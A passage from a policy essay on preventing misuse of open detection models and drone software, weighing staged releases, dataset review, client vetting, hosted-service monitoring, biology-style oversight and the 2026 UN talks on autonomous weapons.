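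The answer could be different for a release that does something new, such as SAM 3, which can save the work of labelling pictures. Meta let people use SAM 3 on a website and published the weights at the same time, but a developer in that position could release the hosted version first and the weights some months later. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months. A delay can't keep a component out of weapons for good, and it postpones the benefits, but it would give the developer time to see what people try to do with the hosted version.

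Suppose a group plans to build a dataset by filming volunteers from drones, to help mountain rescuers. Its members know what they will film and how they will label it, and nobody has a copy yet. A Stanford-style review at this stage could lead them to leave out labels for rifles and uniforms, which rescuers don't need.

The group faces a harder choice over the pictures that rescuers need most. Existing detectors do badly on people who lie still in earth-coloured clothes, and almost as badly at night. Pictures that fixed this would save lives in the mountains, but they would also help a drone find a wounded soldier hiding in a ditch, and changing the labels would not separate the two uses. The group could share the pictures only with rescue services and universities, which is practical for a few hundred requests a year. However, the dataset would then fall under the export rules again, because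 the group would no longer be publishing it. The Duke case also suggests that copies would eventually leak, but Duke had given its videos to everyone from the start, so restricted sharing might prevent leaks for several years.

Suppose an agency offers a freelance programmer $6,000 to fine-tune YOLO11n on 20,000 aerial pictures of trenches, lorries and armoured vehicles. The model must run on a Jetson module, and the agency won't say who wants it. The programmer can tell from the pictures what the model is probably for. If the agency is in the same country, export controls may require nothing of the programmer, who isn't exporting anything.

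A programmer with a duty to ask who the client is, and to turn down the job without a credible answer, would have to send one email and occasionally lose a fee. Clients can have honest reasons for secrecy. A group that documents war crimes may not want its name known, but it can tell the programmer in confidence. The duty would certainly change what the programmer does, but it might not change much for the client, who could find someone else, learn to do the work in a few weeks or give it to an AI coding agent. It still looks like the best trade-off of the five, because the burden is so small and the programmer's contribution would be so direct.

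Many clients would skip the programmer and upload the pictures to a company that fine-tunes models automatically. Nobody there looks at the pictures unless the company chooses to check a sample. A sample of twenty would be enough in this case, and the company could apply the same rule as the programmer.

The volunteers who maintain a library for dividing an area among several robots might receive a message from an army engineering battalion asking for help because its drones collide whenever one of them drops out. The battalion may be clearing mines or planning an attack, and the volunteers can't tell which from the message. Unlike the developers of a detector, though, they know who wants to use their work, and they can ask what the drones are for.

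If the battalion says it is clearing mines, most people would want the volunteers to help. If it describes an attack, volunteers who have made a pledge like ArduPilot's must refuse, and an American among them may need the State Department's approval to help a foreign army. If the battalion lies about its purpose, the duty to refuse won't stop the volunteers from helping with an attack. Refusal matters only when outsiders can't easily fix the fault. The volunteers will probably want to fix an ordinary fault for all their users anyway, and the battalion can download the new version the next day.

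A duty to refuse all armies would stop help with mine clearance, while a duty to follow the sanctions list would allow help with unlawful attacks by an ally. The volunteers could handle the message better with a rule based on the task rather than the customer, but nobody has agreed on one.

A company that hosts a detector on its own computers sees every picture its customers send. It can start with weak evidence, such as a stream of aerial footage from a war zone, and investigate before it acts. The invented check described earlier caught 45 of 50 weapon builders and wrongly flagged about 10,000 other users. At ten minutes per flagged account, the review would take about 1,700 hours a year, which is less than one full-time job. A company with a million users could afford that, and a duty on hosted services would cut off some weapon builders.

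Those builders could move to an open-weight model, and harmless users would lose some privacy. Journalists and aid workers would lose the most, because they upload the footage that looks most suspicious. A careful company would ask such users for an explanation before closing their accounts or reporting them.

Reporting also works only if someone acts on the reports. In September 2026, Tucker reported in *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones* that AI companies were raising alarms and that the Trump administration wasn't acting on them. GovAI recommends that the leading companies closely monitor how America's adversaries use coding agents to develop drones. A company that finds such use can close the account without waiting for the government. It can't warn other suppliers as effectively on its own, which is the best argument for the clearinghouse that Trusilo and Danks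 propose.

### What biology can lend

The most useful part of the biology model is that researchers have to think about misuse before an experiment begins. Universities could require the same for datasets without creating a new institution, since they already have committees that review research on people.

Biology's lists are harder to adapt to detection models. For years, American policy could name 15 dangerous agents and leave most laboratories alone. Detection has no comparable list, because civilian and military users both want to detect people, cars and boats. Regulators could instead list features, as the Fink report listed kinds of experiment. The list might include labels for military equipment, the ability to steer a drone until impact, and software that continues an attack after some drones are lost. A reviewer could check a project against such a list in an hour. However, the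 list would miss general models like SAM 3, whose developers don't choose which objects are detected, and would catch some harmless work, such as software for landing a drone on a moving vehicle.

A laboratory can also keep a dangerous virus in a sealed room and destroy it if the experiment goes wrong. The nearest equivalent for a model is a hosted service whose owner keeps the weights private. Hosting suits drones badly because they need their software on board. Containment also ends if the weights leak or the owner publishes them, and nobody can then collect every copy the way officials can collect forgotten vials of smallpox.

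Conditions on grants would miss many of the most widely used models because companies fund them. Governments could put similar conditions in their purchasing contracts, requiring suppliers of cameras and traffic systems to record which models they use and to check their own customers. That might influence a company like Ultralytics, which sells licences, but it would not affect a developer who gives everything away.

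Review is also simpler in biology. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons, so a review committee never has to ask whether an army would be justified in using one. A committee that reviews tracking models has to answer that kind of question about military uses, or pass it to somebody else.

### Who decides which military uses are misuse?

Governments have tried for more than a decade to agree on rules for weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision.

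An expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. An earlier draft, as quoted by ThePrint, would have required "context appropriate human judgment and control" over autonomous weapons. The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide the next step. Many of them, led by a group of seven that included Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to begin negotiating a binding treaty. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

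The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover the technology. The conference settled on a mandate for the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and left open whether the instrument will be binding. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, said in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that the states had avoided the word "negotiate" and dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also describes a softened agreement.

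The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC (2026)). Both judgements are fair, because the group now has to write an instrument but any member can still block it.

States that want a treaty could stay in the convention and negotiate their own text outside it, as supporters of a ban on cluster bombs did in the Oslo Process in 2007 and 2008. Rauf thinks a similar move depends on how the next two years go. Support for rules is widespread, with 163 states backing a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A treaty without Russia or the United States wouldn't bind the armies that matter most in these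 cases, but it would bind its member states and, through their laws, the developers who live in them.

Even a binding treaty would probably not mention people who publish detectors. It would help them mainly by providing a public definition of misuse that export officials, conferences and licence writers could all adopt. Without one, each of them decides alone. ArduPilot's team refuses to support weapons for anyone, GovAI suggests that companies consider helping vetted defence firms, and American export rules depend mostly on whether the customer's country is an adversary. Volunteers can choose whom to help on any grounds, but a law that punishes developers for helping with misuse has to define misuse, or developers will have to guess how a court will judge a particular war.

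The form of a future rule would affect how easily developers could apply it. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. A programmer could apply such a ban to many requests without taking sides in a war, because a client who wants a drone to recognise and attack people by itself has described the banned weapon. A rule that required human judgement and control would be harder for the programmer to apply, because a detector works the same way whether a soldier approves each target or nobody does, and only the integrator and the army would know which system they had built.
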